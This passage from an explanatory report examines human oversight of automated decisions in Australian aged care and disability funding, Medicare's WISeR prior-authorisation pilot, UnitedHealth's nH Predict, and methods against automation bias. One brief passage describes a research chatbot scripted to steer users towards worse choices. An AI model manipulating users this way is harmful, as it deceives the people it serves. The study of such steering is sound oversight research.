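The department could have avoided that criticism. On 19 October 2025, an official discussing the Royal Commission's recommendation on review and transparency ("Rec 17.1") wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The official was right about the technology, since anyone with the rules and equations could in principle work out a level by hand. But the department did not publish information about the funding algorithm until 6 October 2026, almost a year later and 20 days before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed the release but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

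Without that information, an older woman who thinks her level is wrong can say that she needs more help, but she cannot show whether the assessor entered a wrong answer or the equations gave too little weight to a right one. If the equations are at fault, thousands of other people may have the same problem, and individual reviews are unlikely to uncover it. The audit body that the Royal Commission wanted could look for such patterns.

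### Budgets for disabled people

The government has similar plans for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards computer-guided tools that would generate a person's budget after a needs assessment. Critics call this "robo-planning".

Neither staff nor the tribunal that hears appeals would reportedly be able to change the amount. If so, the tribunal might still find that an assessor had recorded a disability wrongly, but it could not increase a budget that didn't cover someone's recorded needs.

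The tools were not yet in use in 2026, and at the start of July parliament had still not passed the government's wider NDIS legislation. A Senate committee had issued an interim report on the bill. The World Socialist Web Site's *Australia* (2026), which fiercely opposes the bill, took the report as a sign that the government would push it through despite thousands of submissions. Before the tools set any budgets, the government could still follow Taylor Fry's advice on aged care and run them for a period without letting them affect funding. Planners would continue to set the budgets, and the agency could check each large disagreement to see whether the planner or the tool was wrong.

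## Does a required human signature protect patients from automated denials?

The Australian assessment delegate signs a funding level she cannot change. A Medicare pilot began in six US states in January 2026. In the pilot, a clinician can refuse to sign a denial, but she works for a company that earns money when the denial stands. Medicare is public health insurance for Americans who are over 65 or disabled. About half of its 67 million members have traditional Medicare, which the government runs, and the rest have private Medicare Advantage plans, according to the USC Schaeffer Center.

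Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The doctor sends the patient's records to the insurer, which checks them against its coverage rules. Software can pull the relevant facts from the records, compare them with the rules and recommend a decision, or it can forecast how much care the patient will need. Private insurers routinely require prior authorisation, but traditional Medicare has rarely done so, as KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) explains.

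### How a request moves through WISeR

The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. AARP, which represents older Americans, estimates that it affects 6.4 million people. Six technology companies review the requests.

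The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, set out the procedure in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). A doctor sends her request to the company, directly or through the regional contractor that handles her Medicare claims. The company may use software alone to approve the request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case before the company can deny it. The doctor can resubmit a denied request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. She can also treat the patient without asking first, but then the company reviews her claim before Medicare pays it.

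The AI can therefore approve a request on its own, but it is only supposed to support a clinician's decision to deny one. This is sensible because a wrong approval costs Medicare money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. But PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the AI issues an initial decision and the clinician signs off on it. If the clinician sees the recommended denial before reading the records, automation bias may affect the review.

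CMS could find out whether the clinicians are exercising judgement by counting how often they reject a denial that the software recommends. It told applicants that they might have to report approvals, denials, processing times and how often they reversed a denial after a doctor resubmitted the request. It did not mention reporting how often clinicians disagreed with the software.

Appealing is harder than resubmitting. The doctor first has to warn the patient that Medicare will probably not cover the treatment, provide it despite the denial, submit a claim and have Medicare refuse to pay. A patient who can risk a large bill may eventually win an appeal, but one who gives up the treatment has no claim to appeal.

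### What a denial is worth

The companies receive a share of the spending that their denials avert. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for denying a request in advance depends on four things:

payment = average cost of the treatment × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment

The discount allows for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that is suing CMS for records, puts the companies' share at up to 20 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $1,000 on average and the discount is 3 per cent. At the full 20 per cent, with no reduction for quality, the company earns $194 for a denial and nothing for an approval.

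The company loses the $194 if the doctor resubmits successfully or wins on appeal. CMS also pays only once for each patient and treatment, however many times the company denies it, and the company pays to review every resubmission. These rules make it unprofitable to deny requests that doctors are sure to fight for.

Appeals work less well when doctors and patients give up. When a denial is reversed, the company loses the payment and ends up where an approval would have left it, apart from the cost of the extra reviews. A wrong denial still brings in $97 on average if half are reversed, but about $19 if nine in ten are, which might not cover the clinician's time.

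CMS also audits decisions and reduces payments for inaccuracy and lateness. But EFF found in the pilot's data reporting guide that low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. A company that lost 10 per cent could make up the money with about 11 per cent more denials. CMS can withhold payment entirely or remove a company from the pilot, but these stronger sanctions deter a company only if it expects CMS to use them.

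A reviewer may receive a fixed salary and never think about the payment formula, but her employer earns more if she agrees with the denials. The employer also decides how many cases she reviews in a day, what the software shows her and whether to keep her on. None of this proves that any company has told its clinicians to deny more.

### The government's case

Doctors have a financial interest too. Traditional Medicare pays them for each service, so a clinic that gives more injections earns more, whether or not the patients benefit. CMS cites an estimate that 25 per cent of American health spending is waste. By a narrower estimate, traditional Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on services of little or no clinical benefit in 2022. That is a small share of Medicare's total spending, which was $1.03 trillion in 2023 including private plans, but an unnecessary operation can also injure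 the patient.

Earlier schemes give CMS some reason for confidence. After the agency required prior authorisation for certain outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, Medicare's half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of prior authorisation for regular, non-emergency ambulance journeys found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. People in Medicare Advantage, where prior authorisation is common, receive 9.2 per cent fewer low-value services than those in traditional Medicare.

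The ambulance result is the most relevant because it concerns harm as well as spending. But Medicare normally pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care*. Results under that arrangement are a poor guide to what reviewers will do when their employer keeps a share of the savings.

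CMS also chose treatments that are rarely urgent, so that a delay would do less damage. But it may add services that need a faster answer, including air ambulances and cancer treatment, according to a June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained.

### Delays, denials and warnings

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents about 1,000 pages of records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit. The companies in the experiment were supposed to answer requests within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.

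A high denial rate could mean that the companies were refusing good requests or that doctors were making bad ones. The inspector general of the US health department found in 2022 that 13 per cent of denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, according to AcademyHealth (2026). At that rate, about 2,600 of the 20,000 WISeR denials would have been wrong. The actual share could be higher, because the process was new, or lower, because CMS picked treatments that it believed doctors overuse.

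CMS itself had doubts. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced a second release of over 800 pages, which includes letters from CMS to four of the six companies. Hanson quotes several of them:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all to doctors or patients.
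- Virtix, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters and showed "denial patterns that raise questions".
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline to open its online portal.

Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and said they had not affected its clinical reviews. As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care, and they show CMS doing its job as a regulator. They also cover only the first three months of a rushed launch.

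Doctors' complaints give a better idea of what patients went through. In a survey about Innovaccer in March, one doctor described three patients crying at the bedside because they were still waiting for an answer about a procedure for spinal fractures. Like the replies to the nurses' union survey, these complaints do not show how common such cases were.

*Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026), a critical account of the pilot, cites a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, which found that older people in Washington state were waiting two to four times as long for the treatments as before. Approval of routine care took as long as 15 to 20 days. The report was based on a survey of only 16 hospitals, and several of the delays had technical causes that the company might fix.

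The clinician's signature doesn't protect patients from delays. The rule applies only when a company denies a request, so it doesn't cover one that sits in a queue for 83 days. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, but in March Ohio doctors were complaining about waiting weeks for a response.

According to Hanson, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. GAO found in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* that the notice substantially affects the rights of doctors and patients and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. In early December the pilot was still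 running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop it.

### What a fall in treatment can show

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used a large database of electronic health records to count how many of the targeted treatments people in traditional Medicare received each month. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it.

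Use of steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 per cent relative to the trend elsewhere, and use of the other targeted treatments fell by about 20 per cent. Neprash and Barnett also checked treatments that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but never did. Use of these did not change significantly, which suggests that the pilot caused most of the fall in the targeted treatments.

The unadjusted figures, which Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, takes from the study, are a little less tidy:

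| Treatments | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted treatments | −22% | −4% |
| Planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% |

Two-thirds of the gap for injections comes from growth in other states, so the result depends on the assumption that injections would otherwise have grown in the pilot states too. Treatments that WISeR never covered also fell by about 7 per cent in the pilot states relative to other states. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean that something besides the pilot explains a small part of the result.

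Injections were down about 21 per cent in the first quarter but only 9 per cent in the second. The fall in the other treatments barely changed, from 21 to 18 per cent. Barnett suggests in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that doctors may be adapting quickly. If they are learning to fill in the forms, the pilot could add a lot of work without much change in who gets care. Some patients may also have received an injection in spring that they should have had in winter.

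*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February the clinic unexpectedly told him he needed approval, so he had to return about a month later. The clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he did not go. Counting injections would show a delay like his, but not the ten hours of driving or any pain he had while he waited.

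Neprash says the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A 15 per cent fall would be a success if the injections had not helped those patients, but a serious harm if they had kept people walking. To find out, researchers could follow similar patients in pilot and non-pilot states and compare their pain, mobility, surgery and painkiller use. CMS says it may track outcomes including surgery, new painkiller prescriptions, hospital admissions and deaths.

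The published results also don't separate the missing treatments that companies denied from those that doctors never requested. A clinic that finds the paperwork too slow may stop offering an injection to patients who qualify for it. The company earns nothing when this happens, because it is paid only for the requests and claims it denies. But without a request, no clinician reviews these patients' cases, so the required signature cannot help them.

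### nH Predict and the reported 1 per cent target

Medicare Advantage insurers have a stronger incentive to limit care than WISeR's contractors do. The government pays these insurers a set amount for each member, so they can keep much of what they don't spend. After a fall or a stroke, an older member may need weeks in a nursing facility, and every extra day costs the insurer money.

naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth acquired in 2020, used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long such a patient would need to stay, based on the records of earlier patients. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the forecast. The previous target had been 3 per cent. Employees who strayed from it risked discipline or losing their jobs, according to the report.

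One per cent of a 17-day forecast is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left staff almost no discretion. If it was an average across a caseload, an employee could still give one patient three more days, but she would have to take nearly three days from others. Either way, the target discouraged her from using anything she had learned about a patient that was not in the forecast.

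UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage is based on Medicare's criteria. Both claims could be true of the formal decision even if the reported target existed. A case manager might plan for a stay to end on day 17, as forecast, and a doctor might then review the file and sign the denial. The doctor would make the decision, but the forecast would have determined which file reached her and when.

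The same month, the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. The case is known as *Lokken*, after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. The families allege that insurers reverse more than 90 per cent of the nH Predict denials that patients appeal, but that only about 0.2 per cent of members appeal. The first figure, like the success rate of the Australian reviews, does not show how many denials were wrong overall. But if both figures are right, appeals undo only about two denials in every thousand.

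Yaver cites similar, more recent evidence. In June 2026, the health department's inspector general reported that Medicare Advantage insurers had overturned nearly all the appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. The report covers the industry in general and does not show that nH Predict caused the denials.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the *Lokken* claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, and the case moved to the exchange of evidence. The families argue that UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether software had made them instead. A trial on that point would have to examine what the doctors did before they signed.

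### Two rules on who may deny care

Since January 2024, a Medicare rule has required private plans to base decisions about whether care is necessary on each patient's circumstances. According to GoHealth's *Is Medicare Using AI Prior Authorization?*, the rule lets insurers use an algorithm only in ways that account for each person's needs and medical history. CMS explained in guidance that a forecast of how long a patient will stay cannot by itself justify ending her care. If the forecast is 17 days, the insurer still has to assess her condition on day 17.

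The rule also requires the professional who reviews a denial to have expertise relevant to the treatment. Even before 2024, Medicare Advantage plans needed a clinician to review denials made on medical grounds, so human review was already required when the disputed nH Predict denials arose. Under the new rule, a reviewer's signature on a forecast is no longer enough to meet the legal standard.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further in some respects. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional, not software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Any software used must take into account the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. State regulators can inspect the software. But federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 probably would not have helped the *Lokken*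 families.

Both rules make it riskier for an insurer to deny care based only on a forecast. A lawyer or regulator who found an internal target like the one STAT reported could use it as evidence that staff were not judging patients individually. But neither rule forbids such a target outright or changes how much the insurer saves by denying care. A reviewer under pressure to end a stay on day 17 can examine the patient's file, write a reason that mentions the patient's condition, and still reach the decision the reviewer's employer wants.

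One way to change the incentive is to fine a company for each wrong denial, on top of taking back its payment. In the $1,000 example, if patients and doctors got only one wrong denial in ten overturned, the company would keep $194 on each of the other nine, or $1,746. The fine for the tenth would have to exceed that sum to make wrong denials unprofitable. CMS could instead pay a fixed fee for every review, whatever the outcome, as long as it also checked that the reviewers were not rushing.

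## Which working methods keep people judging for themselves?

If Medicare paid WISeR's contractors a fixed fee, they would have no financial reason to prefer denials, but the software's recommendation could still sway a reviewer. Her employer can change what she sees, when she sees it and what she has to do before she signs. A good method helps her reject more of the wrong recommendations (*h* in the earlier formula) without leading her to reject many more of the right ones (*f*).

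### Deciding first

In a decide-first workflow, a doctor examines the case and records her own judgement before the software shows its recommendation. She then keeps her answer or changes it.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. Doctors in the other group answered using the usual reference sources, then pasted their answers into the system, which compared them with its own and pointed out disagreements.

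Doctors who decided first scored 75 per cent before they saw the AI's analysis and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Among doctors who followed the instructions, deciding first took 92 seconds longer per case.

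That trade-off looks poor in a trial where nobody had planted errors in the AI's advice and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group. Seeing advice early is an advantage when the advice is that good. The trial cannot show which group would have been better at noticing bad advice.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast-imaging experiment in which researchers introduced bad advice by secretly shifting 30 per cent of an AI system's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered one in 36.1 per cent of cases. When they had already made their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match an altered rating in 33.9 per cent of cases. The figures count slightly different mistakes, but they give little reason to expect that deciding first offers much protection.

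In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) suggest that this is because someone who has already decided must still make sense of an analysis she took no part in. They discuss software that asks the doctor questions about her reasoning, or sets out evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no trial of either design.

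Asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's analysis leaves a record of how the software changed their decisions, even if deciding first doesn't improve those decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors' scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12. A hospital could get most of this information with a tenth of the extra work by asking doctors to decide first in one case out of ten, chosen at random.

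The AI also has to reach its answer independently. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but saw signs in the transcripts that it had not done so. If the AI bases its answer on the doctor's, their agreement is weak evidence that she is right. It would be safer to give the AI her answer only after it has finished its own analysis.

Radiologists could go further and read every image twice, first alone and then with AI. Bernstein, who led the mock-juror study of radiologists, suggested this to AJMC (2026). But if the second reading took as long as the first, the hospital would save no time by using AI.

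### Forcing a pause

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgement so that a person has to reason before acting. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, take "diagnostic time-outs", or have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested three forms of forcing with a simulated AI. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it. One screen hid the AI's suggestion until the person clicked to see it, one asked for the person's own answer first, and one imposed a 30-second wait. Other screens immediately showed the suggestion with an explanation. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

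| Correctly identified the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success rate on the meals the AI got wrong, though people without AI still did far better. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy on the other meals, from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. It therefore probably raised both *h* and *f*. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so a hospital might as well start with the cheapest, showing the recommendation only on request.

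Buçinca told Communications of the ACM, for its article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, that participants disliked the forcing designs and that people already inclined to reason things through gained most from them. The staff who most need these designs may therefore benefit least, which is a problem for employers. Riva, another researcher in the article, thinks professionals in healthcare or law may be more willing than consumers to put up with the extra effort.

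Later trials are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also reports a new experiment in which 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to steer them, for example towards a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour.

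Without a warning, people followed 71.7 per cent of these suggestions. A warning they could dismiss reduced this to 53.7 per cent. When they had to reply to the warning in writing before continuing, they followed 63.0 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. The written reply therefore added work for no clear benefit, although each group had only about 30 people. The warnings came from a second AI system trained to spot manipulation, and a hospital may have no equivalent system that can tell when its diagnostic software is wrong.

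Forcing can even backfire. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. If a pause came before every recommendation, people would probably click through it without thinking. Pauses make more sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, or for groups of patients the software is often wrong about.

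### Showing fewer recommendations

Software can also withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low and leave the case to the doctor. Suppose its confidence is high for 800 patients out of 1,000 and it is wrong about 1 per cent of them, but wrong about 20 per cent of the other 200. A doctor who accepted every recommendation would make 48 errors. If the software showed her nothing for the 200 and she got 15 per cent of them wrong by herself, the total would fall to 38. If she got 25 per cent wrong, it would rise to 58. Withholding recommendations therefore reduces errors only if she is more accurate than the software on the low-confidence cases.

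Concentrating on borderline cases may also make the work more bearable. In a study by Faas and colleagues, people who checked AI grading felt better about focusing on borderline answers than about going through every one.

Withholding uncertain recommendations does not prevent confident mistakes. The software could have high confidence about the blood thinner because it has no record of the patient's falls. Doctors also need to know why no recommendation appears. In the Nottingham mammography study, readers missed more cancers when the tool left them unmarked, so a blank screen might reassure a doctor just when the software is least certain. Displaying "No recommendation: uncertain" would be safer.

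One method is for the AI to give people information without telling them what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI system led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed as unbiased as those made without AI. Changing the wording takes users almost no time, which makes this one of the more attractive methods, but the study tested it only in an online questionnaire.

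### Explanations and uncertainty

Explanations may not help people see when a system is wrong, although designers often hope they will. A model can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In the Harvard experiment, people who saw an explanation along with the suggestion identified the right ingredient in only 8 per cent of the meals the AI got wrong. Telling them how confident the AI was made no significant difference. Explanations can also lead people to agree with a system when they shouldn't. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

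In the breast-imaging experiment, however, heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI reduced both kinds of mistake, according to AuntMinnieEurope. This may be because a radiologist can look at a highlighted spot in seconds. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people weigh the effort involved when deciding whether to engage with an explanation. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem alone, according to *AI Watchdog*'s summary.

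A long paragraph on why a patient needs a blood thinner would probably fail that test, but a line reading "no information on falls" would pass because the doctor could ask the patient straight away.

Giving people only part of an explanation so that they work out the rest seems to help little. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced agreement with the AI's wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more.

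### Equal effort

If people weigh effort in this way, an employer should make accepting a recommendation about as much work as rejecting it. The screen should not preselect an answer, and both answers should take the same number of clicks. For drug alerts, where following the advice is the harder option, the software could offer a button that changes the dose.

Written reasons make it harder to equalise the effort of accepting and rejecting a recommendation. In the earlier example, a Home Office caseworker with 40 cases a day spent ten minutes explaining each of the four recommendations she rejected. If she also had to explain every acceptance at the same length, the explanations would take more than six and a half hours a day. The office could instead ask for a ten-minute explanation in one case out of ten, chosen at random after she has decided. That would take the same 40 minutes a day,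 and disagreeing would no longer take her extra time.

There is little direct evidence for equal effort, and equal effort would not make anyone better at spotting errors. Rewards for accuracy might do more. In a commentary written with AI assistance, Shimabukuro (2026) describes an experiment in which financial incentives raised the share of faulty AI answers that people overrode from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. Even with incentives and feedback, people's accuracy was 44 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right. In ordinary work, a hospital also can't reward a doctor for catching an error it doesn't know about.

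### Fake threats at the airport

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for bombs and guns that hardly ever appear, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see (Buser, 2023, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*). A doctor who checks very accurate software faces the same difficulty, because its errors are rare. Airports get round it by adding artificial targets to the images. The idea is older than airport screening, and *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, cites a 1964 discussion of it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

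In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the weapon is fake, the software immediately identifies it as fake and removes it, and she examines the bag again. Otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. The software records whether she catches each fake.

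Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first examined how reliable the scores were, meaning how much of the variation between screeners reflected real differences rather than chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, they treat 0.7 as the minimum for comparing groups and recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual.

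In the first half-year, a screener had to see 93 fakes for a reliability of 0.7, 159 for 0.8 and 357 for 0.9. The numbers follow from a standard formula for a test that becomes *k* times as long, where *r* is its original reliability:

new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

By the last half-year, it took 189 fake images to measure screeners' performance with a reliability of 0.7, because most screeners caught nearly all of them and their scores hardly differed. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90 per cent.

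They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners caught 79 per cent of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50 per cent better odds of catching a real one. Scores on the fakes are therefore useful, but they overstate how well screeners detect real items, because screeners caught a larger share of the fakes.

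One reason may be that some fakes are easy to recognise. In an earlier study, screeners said that about a third of the fakes looked unrealistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes threats that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle.

The results support planted threats more as a way to measure vigilance than as a way to improve it. Catch rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had got used to the images.

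### Planting wrong recommendations in a hospital

A hospital cannot simply copy the airport. A screener who misses a fake bomb has not put anything dangerous on the plane. If a hospital attached a wrong recommendation to a current patient's scan and the doctor accepted it, the patient could come to harm unless something stopped her report. Even if a message corrected her immediately, the false advice might still colour how she saw the case. Past cases avoid both problems, and researchers already use them to test radiologists. A radiology department could proceed as follows:

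1. Specialists who will not take the test choose old scans for which later results confirmed the diagnosis. They replace the patient's details with an invented but consistent history, so that the case doesn't stand out.
2. They attach a wrong recommendation to some scans and a correct one to others. The wrong ones resemble mistakes that the software really makes.
3. The system adds the scans to the radiologist's normal list when no urgent patient is waiting.
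4. She reads the scan and signs a report. The system blocks the report, tells her at once that the case was a test and shows her the confirmed diagnosis.
5. A separate team checks that no test report has reached a real patient's record, and suspends the scheme if patients are waiting longer because of it.

Staff should know that the tests exist, as airport screeners do, but not which cases are tests. Test scans with wrong recommendations would measure *h*, and those with correct recommendations would measure *f*. The hospital knows the right answer for every test scan, which it seldom does in daily work.

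If the airport figures carry over, a radiologist would need to see about 100 wrong recommendations before her score meant much. If 3 per cent of her scans came with a wrong recommendation, that would take about 3,300 scans, or 67 working days at 50 scans a day. At the same rate, a clinic doctor who receives ten recommendations a day would need 333 working days, so a clinic should combine its doctors' results and judge the group as a whole. With only 20 tests, a doctor who catches 55 per cent of errors in the long run could easily catch as few as 7 or as many as 15. Disciplining her for a low score would mostly punish bad luck, and might make her afraid to use her own judgement.

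Measuring *f* matters because planted errors could make doctors too suspicious. Buser points out that a person who becomes readier to report a threat will catch more real ones but also raise more false alarms. The earlier reviewers overrode 40 per cent of wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of right ones. With a system that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, they made about 26 errors per 1,000 cases. If planted tests raised the two rates to 60 and 3 per cent, the reviewers would catch two more errors but make about ten new ones, raising the total to about 34. A hospital that counted only the caught errors would miss this increase.

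The method suits scans and paper files better than consultations, because a hospital cannot secretly send a past patient back to a doctor as a test. Simulation could partly make up for this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* set up an online clinic in which doctors spoke to patients played by a language model, and checked for diagnoses that matched wrong AI suggestions. However, the doctors know that such patients are not real and may be more careful than they would be on a busy afternoon.

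Planted cases also can't reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warned in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that even experienced colleagues might overlook a change in performance after a software update. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI system on a separate set of cases that represent its own patients. These tests don't take doctors' attention away from current patients, and the hospital would learn from them which mistakes to plant.

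### Where the methods run out

All these methods assume that the person has time to think and the authority to act on her conclusions. Gaube and colleagues count the time available for reviewing AI outputs as part of how an organisation sets up oversight, so a reviewer can seldom create it for herself. In the doctors' trial, deciding first took at least an extra minute. If the Israeli officers' account is accurate, a 20-second check left no time for that.

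A pause or a better explanation would not have helped Melissa Beebe, who already knew that the sepsis alert was wrong but needed a doctor's permission to act. Before running the algorithm, an aged care assessor in Australia could write down the funding level she thought was right. The department would then learn how often its assessors disagreed with the result, but the older person's funding would not change.

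## Can a patient or citizen refuse the system?

An older Australian who distrusts the aged care algorithm can decline the assessment, but then she gets no funded care, because nobody may set her level of care without the algorithm. The man with the irregular heartbeat seems to have more choice, since he can turn down the blood thinner for any reason or none. It is less clear whether he can refuse the software and have his doctor plan his treatment without it.

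### The moral case

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have the right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI and have a doctor do both instead. Under their proposal, a hospital could still use equipment that contains AI. They gave three reasons: doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it; AI systems can be biased, and it is often hard to see how they reach a result; and patients may have rational concerns about what medical AI will do to society.

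The last reason applies even if the software is good for the patient. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, say the right to refuse protects the citizen "as a political actor". Someone who thinks hospitals depend too much on a few suppliers could refuse their software in protest and accept a slower or less accurate diagnosis. The concern has to be rational, and the patient has to be able to justify it to people who don't share his outlook.

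That condition is awkward because somebody would have to decide whose concerns qualify. A reply, *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), objects that hospitals would end up judging each patient's ideology or religion. It bases the right on social pluralism and individual autonomy instead, so the patient's reasons would not matter. But a patient could not use the right to make a doctor cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, and the right would lapse if it cost too much or deprived other patients of adequate care.

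### Huq's doubts

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found no general justification for such a right. The paper mainly concerns decisions by the state, such as who receives welfare or bail.

He first argues that a person can fairly demand a process that makes acceptably few mistakes, but that machines often make fewer than people do. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective tool for finding defective water pipes because of community pressure. The people who then chose which pipes to inspect found defective ones far less often.

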